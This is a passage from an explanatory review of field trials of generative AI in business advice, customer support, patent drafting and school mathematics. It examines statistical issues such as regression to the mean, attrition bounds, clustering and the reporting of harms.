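Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some of the owners, chosen at random, a business adviser powered by GPT-4. The abstract of the published version reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, and those doing well may have done over 15% better. The gap between the two effects was more than 0.20 standard deviations.

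Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Otis and colleagues, the groups differed in which advice they put into practice. A support agent or a writer can often use a suggestion as it stands, but an owner has to work out which of several plausible ideas suits her shop.

With 640 people and one measurement each, the formula above gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, too large to establish a gap of 0.20. Adjusting for earlier profits or measuring each business several times can reduce the standard error considerably, so readers need to know how the researchers did this. The estimates have also changed slightly between drafts. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues put the loss among low performers at about 8%.

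*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer-service field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, is closer to the original study. AI shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but it disrupted the workflow of top-performing agents, which supports the idea that the best agents have less to gain. However, customers were no less likely to come back within three days, so AI improved the conversation more than it helped solve the problem. The Boston wet-lab trial found no clear differences between its subgroups, but with only nine successes in total, it was very unlikely to detect any.

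### Regression to the mean

People who score badly on a test have probably had some bad luck as well as low skill, and luck tends not to repeat. On a second test, low scorers therefore tend to rise towards the average and high scorers tend to fall, even if nothing has changed. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, a before-and-after comparison overstates improvement among low scorers and understates it among high scorers.

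In this invented example, scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and half of the variation comes from lasting skill and half from luck. AI adds exactly 14 points to everyone's score.

| Group on the first test | First score | Second score without AI | Second score with AI | Change from own first score, with AI | Effect of AI within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 42 | 46 | 60 | +43% | 14 points |
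| Upper half | 58 | 54 | 68 | +17% | 14 points |

Both percentages match those for the consultants, although everyone in the example benefits equally. 43% and 17% are therefore not enough to tell whether the consultants benefited equally. They may not have, since other numbers in the example would give other results. The assumption that half of the variation is luck is not extreme. In Noy and Zhang's control arm, people four points apart on the first task were on average only about 1.7 points apart on the second.

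The last column shows the remedy, which is to compare low scorers who got AI with low scorers who did not. Both groups drift upwards by the same amount, so the drift cancels out. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had a control arm, so their data allow this comparison. Noy and Zhang's test already makes it, and so does the Kenyan experiment. In a before-and-after comparison, regression to the mean would have made the struggling Kenyan businesses look better.

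The customer-support study is more exposed to regression to the mean. Its model includes agents without AI, but assumes that each month affected agents of every skill level equally. If agents in the lowest fifth had recently been unlucky, their recovery would count partly as an effect of AI. The three-month average and the comparison with each agent's whole earlier record both reduce this problem.

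Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for convergence by plotting output over time for the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents. Output rose in all three groups after agents got the AI, and the researchers saw no strong evidence of convergence. But the plot has no comparison group, and gains from experience could hide a fall among the top third. A better check would follow equally low-ranked agents over the same months who did not have the AI.

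Regression to the mean probably explains some of the gap in gains between the lowest and highest fifths, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Their gains average 0.27 problems an hour, close to the 0.30 in the middle, so the pattern could arise if everyone gained about 0.3 and luck moved each end by about a quarter of a problem an hour. The lowest fifth gained 0.53, or 36%, which implies that they started at about 1.46, or 0.5 below the average. About half of that shortfall would then have to be bad luck, which seems a lot for a three-month average.

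The results by time in the job are better evidence here, because luck doesn't determine which agents count as new. But an agent with less than a month in the job has almost no earlier record, so the estimate of 0.71 depends heavily on how quickly other newcomers improved.

Regression to the mean could also explain why resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the highest-ranked agents, since the researchers used those same measures to rank them. But the longest-serving agents showed small declines too, which makes it more plausible that AI assistance worsened the best agents' performance.

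### Ceilings and scales

A scoring system can hide gains at the top. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by two points on a scale that ends at 7. Someone who would have scored 3 gets 5, while someone who would have scored 6 gets 7, so the second person's recorded gain is only one point. A randomized comparison within skill groups does not fix this, because the scale cuts off the better group's scores only in the AI arm.

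This probably did not matter much for Noy and Zhang. Their control-arm results imply that even people who got a 7 on the first task averaged only about 5 on the second, which left room for improvement. Grades were limited more by the quality of ChatGPT's writing in early 2023, because so many people submitted it almost unchanged. A better model could raise the grades of strong writers too.

Who appears to gain most from AI can also depend on the units. Suppose AI raises a novice from 2 tasks an hour to 3, and an expert from 5 to 6.2. The expert gains more tasks per hour (1.2 versus 1), but the novice has the larger percentage gain (50% versus 24%).

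| Measure | Novice | Expert | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage increase | 50% | 24% | Novice |
| Extra tasks per hour | 1 | 1.2 | Expert |
| Minutes saved per task | 10 | 2.3 | Novice |

All three rows are correct. An employer who pays the same licence fee for each person may care most about extra tasks, in which case the expert's licence is the better buy. Authors should therefore report each group's starting level as well as its percentage gain.

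The gap in the customer-support study does not depend on the units, because the top fifth gained almost nothing on either scale. The Kenyan result is even more robust, since changing units cannot turn a loss into a gain. The consultants' gains of 43% and 17% would be equal in points only if the upper group's starting scores had been two and a half times the lower group's, so units alone probably don't explain the difference.

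| Study | Meaning of skill | Regression to the mean | Score ceiling | Choice of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Recent performance; time in the job | Exposed for performance, protected for time in the job | Unlikely for problems resolved per hour | Little effect on the gap between top and bottom |
| Noy and Zhang | Grade on a first task | Protected | Possible but probably minor | Matters, since grades and minutes give different answers |
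| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Score on an assessment task | Exposed in the 43% and 17% | Possible | Unlikely to explain the whole gap |
| Cui and colleagues | Experience | Protected | Unlikely for counts of pull requests | Exposed if the groups started at different levels |
| Otis and colleagues | Earlier business performance | Protected | Unlikely for revenues and profits | Protected, since the effects have opposite signs |

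### How much of the claim survives

The evidence for the claim is strongest for short writing tasks in which the AI's answer is already better than a weak performer's and the user can submit it almost unchanged. Noy and Zhang's experiment supports the claim there with a proper interaction test. The claim probably also holds for customer support, where the results by time in the job and the Alibaba experiment make up for some of the weaknesses in the ranking by performance. The evidence for consultants is weaker than the two famous percentages suggest, and the Copilot trials are too imprecise to show much about programmers.

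The claim that AI helps less-skilled workers most does not hold as a general rule. When people have to choose among an AI's suggestions and act on them, poor judgement can make the AI harmful, as apparently happened with the struggling Kenyan businesses. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), which draws on a review of experiments, similarly concludes that gains depend on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

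"Less skilled" also means something different in almost every study. A new employee can be an excellent programmer, and someone with ten years in marketing can still write poor press releases. The best evidence is about people who did badly at the same kind of task shortly beforehand. It does not necessarily apply to people with less education or to junior members of a profession, whom a trial with patent lawyers also compares with senior ones.

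A narrower gap in performance does not necessarily mean a narrower gap in pay, and Lichtinger questions the assumption that it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on whom the company hired afterwards. They estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. If it had cut those hours by hiring fewer beginners, the group with the largest measured gains could have lost out.

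## The patent-lawyer trial: when a third of participants do not finish

An AI assistant can raise a beginner's output without teaching the beginner anything. In the customer-support study, outages gave only a rough idea of what agents could do alone. A planned unassisted test, in which researchers take the AI away and measure again, gives better evidence. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers included such a test in a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Autor's MIT Economics page lists their working paper, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, under October 2026.

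A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define the protection the inventor wants. A claim can read well and still protect the wrong thing, so grading one takes an expert. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a plan with two parts. In the first, lawyers would complete standard tasks shortly after joining and again three months later. They would write five to eight further claims and a detailed description from an inventor's notes, figures and a main claim, then correct two sample drafts. They would have up to four hours, spread over a week. The second part would compare the patents they drafted in their ordinary work for Google.

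The AI arm received training and a specialized drafting tool for both the tests and daily work, while the control arm worked as usual. Market Business News reports that independent attorneys scored the standard tasks without knowing which arm each lawyer was in. They scored the AI arm's drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control arm's at the 10-day test and 0.38 higher at the 90-day test. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the control arm to about its 65th percentile.

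The Greek business site newmoney puts the 90-day gain at about 11 percentage points in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. This is consistent with a gain of 0.38 standard deviations if the researchers converted the scores to percentile ranks, because ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29 points, and 0.38 × 29 is about 11.

The time savings were smaller and less certain. According to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, lawyers with AI reported saving about 10 minutes on a task that otherwise took 112. By 90 days the saving was no longer statistically significant.

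### Forty-two people

Market Business News and La Gaceta both report that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full protocol, so 42 (32%) did not. Neither gives the number assigned to each arm, the number who started, how many of the 42 came from each arm, why they stopped, or how many lawyers each result is based on. The 10-day score could include more than 91 lawyers, since someone who completed the first task and left a month later could still be counted.

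In METR's second trial, reluctant developers mostly stayed out or held back tasks before randomization. The patent lawyers dropped out after they had been assigned to an arm, so losing them can bias the comparison. The finishers are comparable only if the same kinds of people left both arms. A lawyer in the AI arm might leave because the tool is clumsy, while one in the control arm might leave because three months of tests without a new tool is not worth the time.

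Losing the same share of participants from each arm would not rule out bias. Suppose each arm lost 32%, AI had no effect, and skill was normally distributed. Suppose also that better drafters were somewhat more likely to finish in the AI arm (a correlation of 0.2 between skill and the tendency to finish) and somewhat less likely to finish in the control arm (−0.2). The finishers in the AI arm would then be ahead by about 0.2 standard deviations. Correlations of about 0.37 and −0.37 would produce the whole 0.38 difference.

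Such strong selection in opposite directions seems unlikely, so attrition probably does not explain the entire drafting gain, though it could explain a good part of it. The 10-day result also suggests that attrition is not the full explanation. That estimate, 0.34, is close to the later figure, and attrition would have little effect on it if nearly everyone completed the first task.

### What the missing people could have done

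Researchers need the counts by arm to calculate how far missing results could move an estimate. Consider an invented trial with the same totals as the real one. Researchers assign 88 lawyers to the AI arm and 45 to the control arm, close to the two-to-one ratio that Autor registered. In the AI arm, 55 lawyers finish (62.5%), and in the control arm, 36 finish (80%). The outcome is whether a draft passes expert review.

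| Treatment of the missing lawyers | AI arm passing | Control arm passing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 33 of 55 (60%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | +10 points |
| Worst case for AI | 33 of 88 (37.5%) | 27 of 45 (60%) | −22.5 points |
| Best case for AI | 66 of 88 (75%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | +35 points |
| Lower Lee bound | 33 of 55 (60%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | −4 points |
| Upper Lee bound | 33 of 55 (60%) | 10 of 28 (36%) | +24 points |

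For the worst case, the researchers count every missing lawyer in the AI arm as a failure and every missing lawyer in the control arm as a pass. For the best case, they do the reverse. The gap between the two results is always the sum of the two arms' attrition rates, here 37.5 + 20 = 57.5 percentage points. Recruiting more people would not narrow the gap unless a larger share of them finished.

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they add the assumption that assignment to AI doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. In the invented trial, a larger share finished without AI, so under this assumption about 8 of the 36 control finishers would have left if assigned to AI. Nobody knows which 8, so the researchers calculate the effect twice, once without 8 control finishers who failed and once without 8 who passed. The two results bound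 the effect of AI on people who would have finished whichever arm they were in. Both bounds also have sampling error, as any estimate from so few people does.

The assumption is doubtful for a trial like this one, since a new tool could drive some lawyers away and keep others interested. When attrition is equal in both arms, the method relies entirely on this assumption to rule out attrition bias. It removes nobody, so the Lee bounds equal the plain difference between finishers, even if different kinds of people left each arm.

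The published totals allow a rough worst-case calculation for the real trial. If both arms lost 32% and the finishers differed by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the bounds run from about −24 to +39. The finishers' gain would have to exceed 46 points to keep the lower bound above zero, and few real effects are that large. Worst-case bounds are therefore too harsh to use as a pass mark here, but they show that any conclusion about all 133 lawyers at 90 days depends on assumptions about those who left.

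### The What Works Clearinghouse rule

The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to judge education research, has a rule for deciding when attrition is too high. The rule combines overall attrition (the share lost from the whole trial) with differential attrition (the gap between the arms' rates). The more people a trial loses overall, the smaller the gap allowed. The Clearinghouse sets the limits using a model of how strongly leaving might be related to outcomes, and aims to keep the likely bias below 0.05 standard deviations.

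Reviewers use an optimistic limit when people probably left for reasons unrelated to the intervention, such as a family moving away, and a cautious limit when the intervention may have influenced who left. With 10% lost overall, the cautious limit is a gap of about 6 percentage points between arms, and the optimistic limit is about 11. With 32% lost, as in the patent trial, the limits fall to about 4 and 8. The table applies both limits to four ways of dividing the 42 losses, again assuming arms of 88 and 45.

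| Lost from AI arm | Lost from control arm | Gap | Cautious limit | Optimistic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (31.8%) | 14 (31.1%) | 0.7 points | Passes | Passes |
| 26 (29.5%) | 16 (35.6%) | 6.0 points | Fails | Passes |
| 30 (34.1%) | 12 (26.7%) | 7.4 points | Fails | Passes |
| 33 (37.5%) | 9 (20.0%) | 17.5 points | Fails | Fails |

The cautious limit seems right here because only one arm had a new tool for three months. Under that limit, losing two more or two fewer lawyers from one arm can decide whether the trial passes, so the total of 91 is not enough to judge it.

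A trial that fails can still earn a lower rating if the people left in each arm were similar at the start. A baseline difference of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable. Between 0.05 and 0.25, the researchers have to adjust for it, and above 0.25 the trial cannot meet the standard. Similarity might be hard to show in the patent trial, because Autor's registered plan has no drafting test for each lawyer before the AI arm gets the tool. The plan includes at least five earlier patents from each firm, but those describe firms better than individual lawyers. Data on years of experience would help somewhat.

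The rule is for education studies, and trials of patent lawyers don't have to follow it. It also sets a limit on the bias expected under a model, so a trial can meet the rule and still be biased, as in the example of equal losses above.

### Who did better without AI

At the end of the trial, the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. Market Business News reports that the gains came mainly from lawyers with at least seven years' experience. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their results varied more.

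On average, then, juniors who had used AI for three months did about as well without it as juniors who had never had it. That is disappointing if their firm hoped the tool would train them, but it is not evidence that AI eroded their skills. The wider spread could mean that AI helped some juniors and harmed others. In a group this small, it could also come from a few unusual scores.

This result is more fragile than the drafting gain. If the 91 finishers divide evenly by experience and two to one by arm, each experience group has about 30 lawyers with AI and 15 without. With one score per lawyer and no adjustments, the difference between the two groups' effects would need to be almost 0.9 standard deviations to be significant in an interaction test. Attrition also matters more here. If experienced lawyers who disliked the tool left the AI arm and were also weaker reviewers, those who stayed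 would appear to have learned from the tool. Readers need the flow diagram split by both arm and experience.

It is also unclear when the researchers chose seven years as the dividing line. Autor's entry in the AEA RCT Registry refers only to "junior and expert" lawyers. It lists skill acquisition among the questions, but the primary outcomes are quality, time, perceived gains and satisfaction, with no separate score for work without AI. Part of the entry is not public, so the researchers may have specified the seven-year cutoff and a separate score there.

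An experiment with law students appears to contradict the result for juniors. *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, in the National Law Review, describes a trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. One group used AI to summarise legal sources, which raised their performance on that task by roughly 50% to 70%. They then applied the material to a client's problem without AI, and did better than students who had no AI for either task.

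However, the second task built on the first, and the researchers attribute the later advantage to better initial work. A student with a better summary can give better advice without becoming a better lawyer. The patent lawyers' final review is closer to a test of lasting skill, so the two findings are compatible.

In the last stage of the Minnesota trial, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos improved and strong ones often got worse. The researchers suggest that AI can dilute careful reasoning, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and this stage had no group revising without AI.

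### Google's part in the trial

CONSORT 2025 asks authors to report who funded a trial, what role the funder had in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting (item 5a), and their own conflicts of interest (item 5b). Here, "Funded by Google" would omit most of Google's involvement. Google also employs six of the seven authors and supplied the AI tool. The participating firms draft patents for Google, and under the registered plan, its in-house patent lawyers would grade the drafts from ordinary work. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), lists Autor as a Google Tech & Society Visiting Fellow.

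According to Autor's registry entry, the AI arm would be twice as large as the control arm, partly because of recruitment constraints and partly to meet "Google product user acquisition goals". Unequal arms reduce a trial's precision but do not bias it. A two-to-one split needs 12.5% more people than an even one for the same standard error, so 133 lawyers provide about as much information as 118 in equal arms. The plan allowed for up to 350. The entry's fields for the smallest detectable effect and for ethics approval are blank.

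These ties could affect some registered outcomes more than others. A lawyer who depends on Google for work may hesitate to call its tool slow or unpleasant, so the self-reported time savings and satisfaction deserve the most suspicion. Grading by independent attorneys who don't know the assignments protects much better against this bias. Google's own lawyers would also grade without knowing who had used AI, but they may have firm views about the technology. *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* (Davis, 2026) reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI drafts in blind tests. A grader who recognises the style of AI writing is no longer blind, and the researchers could check for this by asking graders to guess each draft's arm.

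The paper reports no gain among juniors. A company selling AI would not choose to publicise that result, so including it counts somewhat in the researchers' favour.

Readers also need a description of the tool, including what it could do that an ordinary chatbot could not. Market Business News describes it as custom, so the results may not carry over to a general chatbot or a rival's drafting software.

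The firms' ties to Google may also have affected who finished. A firm that wants to please a client has more reason to keep its lawyers using the client's tool than to keep the control arm filling in tests. The paper should therefore report whether each of the 42 lawyers chose to stop or was withdrawn by the firm.

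## The Turkish school mathematics trial: practice scores against learning

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports on a trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. The journal version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in 2025 with the same headline percentages. The students took a test without AI straight after practising with it, whereas the patent lawyers took theirs after three months with the tool. Each lesson therefore produced one score with AI and one without it.

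Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The arms differed only in the resources students had during practice. The control arm had notes and a textbook. A second arm had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that used GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected students to make.

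### A gain of 48% and a loss of 17%

The control arm averaged 0.284 out of 1 in practice and 0.321 in the exam. The table shows how far the other two arms differed from it. Bastani and colleagues report standard errors for their main analysis but no confidence intervals, so the intervals here extend about two standard errors either side of each estimate.

| Score | Arm | Difference from control | 95% confidence interval | Relative change |
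|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI | GPT Base | +0.137 | +0.076 to +0.198 | +48% |
| Practice, with AI | GPT Tutor | +0.361 | +0.298 to +0.424 | +127% |
| Exam, without AI | GPT Base | −0.054 | −0.097 to −0.011 | −17% |
| Exam, without AI | GPT Tutor | −0.004 | −0.029 to +0.021 | −1% |

GPT Base raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on the exam, which they took without it. The same students did both in the same 90 minutes. A company testing the tool could have stopped after the practice problems and reported only the gain, while a researcher who looked only at the exam would have reported only the loss. Both scores counted towards students' grades, but using their plain average as the trial's outcome would have shown a gain of about 14% and hidden the exam loss.

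The practice score is a reasonable outcome for someone who will always have AI and only needs the answer. A school that wants its students to understand mathematics should care more about the exam. But students took the exam only minutes after practising, so it cannot show whether the difference lasted even a week. The safer reading is that students learned less from practising with GPT Base than others did from practising with a textbook. The exam doesn't show that they lost any ability they already had, because they took no test at the start of each session.

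The loss is about five points out of 100, from 32 to 27. The interval ranges from a 3% loss, which a teacher might never notice, to a 30% loss, which would be very serious.

A likely reason is how students used GPT Base. In the chat logs, they mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Yet students did not do clearly worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to use faulty logic on the matching practice problem, which suggests they were not learning its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying answers without thinking through the problems.

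Students with GPT Base didn't notice the loss and rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control arm did. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the control arm, but they hadn't. The developers in METR's trial similarly misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

Support for the claim that AI helps weaker performers most also depends on which outcome is measured. During practice, GPT Base helped students with below-median grades more than the others, and the interaction was statistically significant. On the exam, the two groups' losses did not differ significantly.

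### What one more student in a class is worth

Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to an arm. This stops students in different arms from sitting together and sharing a chatbot, but each student adds less information because classmates have the same teacher and timetable, so their scores tend to be alike.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If individual scores have variance σ², the average of a class of m students has variance:

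(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance for m unrelated students. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With 25 students in a class and ρ = 0.15, it is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so 1,000 students provide about as much information as 217 students randomized individually. Making classes larger adds little precision, because a class of any size never provides more information than 1/ρ unrelated students, or 6.7 here. A researcher who wants more precision therefore has to recruit more classes.

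Ignoring the design effect here makes standard errors too small by a factor of √4.6, or about 2.1. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time would then give them about 36% of the time.

With very few classes, no statistical method helps much. *AI-supported teaching and student engagement* compared AI-supported and conventional teaching in four existing vocational education classes, without randomization. Its supplementary analysis allows for clustering, but four class averages are too few to estimate how much classes normally differ. In a simple comparison of those averages, the gap between the two conditions would have to be more than 4.3 standard errors to be significant, instead of the usual two.

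In their main analysis, Bastani and colleagues correctly calculate standard errors that allow for similarity within classes. For the drop in exam scores with GPT Base, this raises the standard error from 0.018 to 0.022, which increases the variance by about half. The increase is much smaller than 4.6-fold because the model already adjusts for previous grades, teacher and grade level, which explain much of what classmates have in common. The paper does not give ρ, which anyone planning a similar trial would want.

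### The registered analysis

Bastani and colleagues pre-registered three t-tests, each comparing two arms, but they report these in an appendix and use a different model for their main analysis. In the t-tests, the exam loss with GPT Base was 0.035, or 11%, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.057. The headline loss is about 1.5 times as large.

The registered interval is also too narrow. Its width is about what one would get by treating every exam paper as independent and ignoring classes. With the main model's standard error of 0.022, the interval would run from a loss of 0.078 to a gain of 0.008, which includes zero. The true standard error is probably larger still, because this comparison, unlike the main model, does not adjust for previous grades.

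The evidence for the loss therefore depends on adjustments that the researchers did not register. The adjustments are sensible because, with so few classes, one arm can easily end up with more demanding teachers or stricter graders, and a plain t-test would not separate that difference from an effect of AI. The loss also remains when the researchers vary the sample and the adjustments, ranging from 0.041 to 0.069 and always significant at the 5% level. Still, the evidence that GPT Base raised practice scores is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered exam scores.

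The claim that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm needs a direct comparison between the two AI arms. The registered tests include this comparison, and the GPT Tutor arm scored 0.028 higher on the exam (P = 0.019), but the tests again do not account for classes. The estimate also comes from a single school, and the safeguards depended on teachers writing out solutions for every problem.

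### Two sets of counts

A report on a trial that randomizes classes should count both classes and students at each stage, as with developers and tasks in METR's trial. Bastani and colleagues don't include a flow diagram, but their paper gives most of the student numbers.

| Stage | Classes | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | About 50 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Completed the background survey | Not applicable | 943 |
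| Excluded as honours classes | 6 | 104 |
| Main analysis, control | Not given | 320 |
| Main analysis, GPT Base | Not given | 242 |
| Main analysis, GPT Tutor | Not given | 277 |

The number of classes in each arm, which matters most for judging precision, is missing. One analysis in the appendix uses 172 class sessions, and each class had at most four sessions, so there were at least 43 classes, or about 14 per arm if the researchers divided them evenly.

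The main analysis excludes, after assignment, students who did not complete the survey. Students were still completing it during the semester, after some had begun using the AI, so the AI could have affected who responded and biased the result. Including the non-responders raises the exam loss from 0.054 to 0.069, so excluding them did not create the loss.

Bastani and colleagues report other departures from the plan well. In three class sessions in the main sample, students did not get the AI they were supposed to have, once because the laptops arrived late. The researchers keep these sessions in their assigned arm, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires, and show that dropping them does not change the results. Students missed 12.3% of sessions, with no significant difference between arms. The paper also includes the practice problems and example instructions for both versions of the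 chatbot, but it identifies the model only as GPT-4, without a version.

How the researchers assigned classes to arms is less clear. They used an optimization program that balanced the arms and kept the timetable workable with 52 laptops. They write that they randomized classes, but also that students' arms were random because the school had placed students in classes at random. They don't explain which part of the program's assignment was random. Random placement of students would make the students comparable across arms, but not their teachers or lesson times.

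The researchers hired graduate students to mark the work so that teachers' opinions of their own students would not affect the scores. They call the marking blinded but do not say whether the graders knew which arm each class was in. Each grader marked whole classes, so a strict grader could lower every score in a class. The main model adjusts for this, but the registered t-tests do not.

### A different class, and a later test

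Kestin and colleagues' trial at Harvard, published in 2025, seems to contradict the Turkish result. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, fewer than 200 physics undergraduates took part, and they learned more than twice as much in less time with an AI tutor in their dorm as in their usual class. They took brief tests immediately before and after each lesson. Comparing the two scores shows how much each student gained during the lesson, which is an advantage over the Turkish design, but the second test came too soon to show whether they remembered what they learned.

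The two trials also used different comparators. In Turkey, every student had the teacher's lesson and AI replaced textbook practice, while at Harvard AI replaced the lesson itself. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes the replaced class as active learning, in which students work on problems in class instead of only listening. That is a demanding comparator, but the students using AI could also work at their own pace in their dorms and avoid the walk to class. The Harvard trial estimates the combined effect of the AI and these conditions, so a printed guide for studying alone might have produced some of the gain.

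A report that says "twice as much" also needs to give the underlying scores, because the phrase could describe a small gain or a large one. The two trials are compatible, since a carefully designed tutor could teach more than a class does, while an ordinary chatbot makes practice less effective.

More recent trials have measured learning later, or compared something other than AI with no AI.

| Trial | Unit randomized | Comparison | Timing of the test |
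|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Classes | Practice with notes and a textbook | Same session |
| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | Students | Usual physics class | Straight after the lesson |
| NUMI, Hamilton County | Students | Practice without the AI tutor | One week later |
| Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, Turkey | Teachers | Teaching as usual | Includes standardized final exams |

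*NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the plan for the third trial, describes an experiment in middle-school mathematics classes. Researchers randomly chose which students got an AI tutor and which of two sets of topics each student practised. A week later, every student took a test on both sets. The main comparison, between each student's scores on practised and unpractised topics, measures how much they learned from practice. The Turkish trial has no such baseline, so it cannot show whether students with GPT Base learned a little from practice or nothing. Randomizing individual students also avoids most of the design effect, although classmates in different arms can help each other.

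The plan is dated 9 April 2026, but the researchers did not submit the registry entry, *NUMI* (2026), until 24 May. The plan describes the randomization and the delayed test in the past tense. The researchers may well have written the plan before looking at the results, but the registry date is not evidence of that.

Sungu, who also worked on the first Turkish trial, gave the AI to teachers in the second. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the researchers randomly assigned teachers in 14 Turkish schools either to teach as usual or to have access to a tool based on GPT-4o. FutureEd reports that the harm was greatest among students of teachers who had been weaker before the trial, and that those students also scored lower on standardized final exams. The exams are a strong outcome because they come later and are independent of the tool. But the claim that the harm was greater for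 weaker teachers' students needs an interaction test, and the precision of that test depends mainly on the number of teachers rather than the number of students.

In another follow-up, Bastani and Chung compared two ways of ordering problems. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* reports that students with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than those with the standard sequence. This difference estimates the benefit of personalizing the order of problems, so a school deciding whether to introduce an AI tutor can't use it to estimate the benefit of having one.

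### Pooled estimates

Headteachers are more likely to see an average of many studies than any one trial. A prominent example was Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis, *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking*, which combined 51 studies and reported a large positive effect on learning performance. The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026, after other papers had cited it hundreds of times. Landymore reports in *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted* that the publisher cited discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis.

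The underlying studies also had problems. Ben Williamson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes several reviews of them in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an essay republished by the National Education Policy Center. Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind two meta-analyses, including the retracted one. In most of these studies, the ChatGPT and control groups did not receive comparable teaching, and many reports lacked the detail needed to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the rest of the lesson. CONSORT item 13 asks for this detail.

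Lawson and colleagues also found that the meta-analyses mixed different kinds of measurement as learning outcomes. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base had an effect of +0.48 standard deviations (the usual unit for pooling) on practice and −0.19 on the exam. Someone compiling a meta-analysis could enter either number as "performance in mathematics", and that choice would determine whether the trial counted as evidence for AI or against it.

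Bartoš and colleagues examined almost 70 meta-analyses on AI and learning and found severe publication bias, meaning studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. Results also varied enormously between studies. They think AI could plausibly help students learn, but consider the evidence too weak to support concrete recommendations to schools. Their paper is a preprint, as is a harsher audit by O'Neill, who concluded that none of the meta-analyses he examined provided a valid basis for its claims. Better reporting of published trials would help with the missing detail about lessons and outcomes, but finding unpublished trials requires researchers to register every trial before it starts.

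## Chatbot, tutoring and clinic trials: how harms are recorded or missed

The researchers found the exam loss among the Turkish students because they had planned an exam without AI. Researchers usually miss harms they don't plan to look for, which is a long-standing problem in medicine. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides that occurred. It also covers earlier assessments of 522 trials, in which reporting of the recommended harms items ranged from 9% to 69%.

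Junqueira and colleagues' guideline adds harms to the CONSORT checklist item by item. Researchers who plan to look for a harm should define it and name the instrument, the form of the result and the time of measurement. A trial can miss a harm by measuring at the wrong time. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that checked for a clotting disorder only on days 1 to 5, although the disorder develops 5 to 14 days after a patient starts the drug heparin. The Turkish exam had a similar limitation because students took it minutes after practice.

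Authors should then report each harm by arm, with the number of people analysed, which may differ from the number analysed for benefits. Drug researchers often count harms only among people who took at least one dose, and an AI researcher might count them among people who opened the tool at least once. The flow diagram should show who stopped because of a harm. The guideline's example, from a trial of a growth drug, lists an adverse event separately from withdrawn consent. Authors who found no harms should report zero.

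Junqueira and colleagues advise against calling an intervention "safe", because readers may think it causes no harm when the authors only judged that the benefits outweighed the harms. They also advise against reporting only events above a frequency threshold, such as 5% of participants.

Hopewell and colleagues also cover harms in CONSORT 2025, but medical researchers often don't fully follow such guidance. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy*, a systematic review, checked eight trials against the 2022 harms guideline. The median trial met 50% of the items, and none reached the 70% that the reviewers considered adequate.

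### Asking everyone, or waiting for complaints

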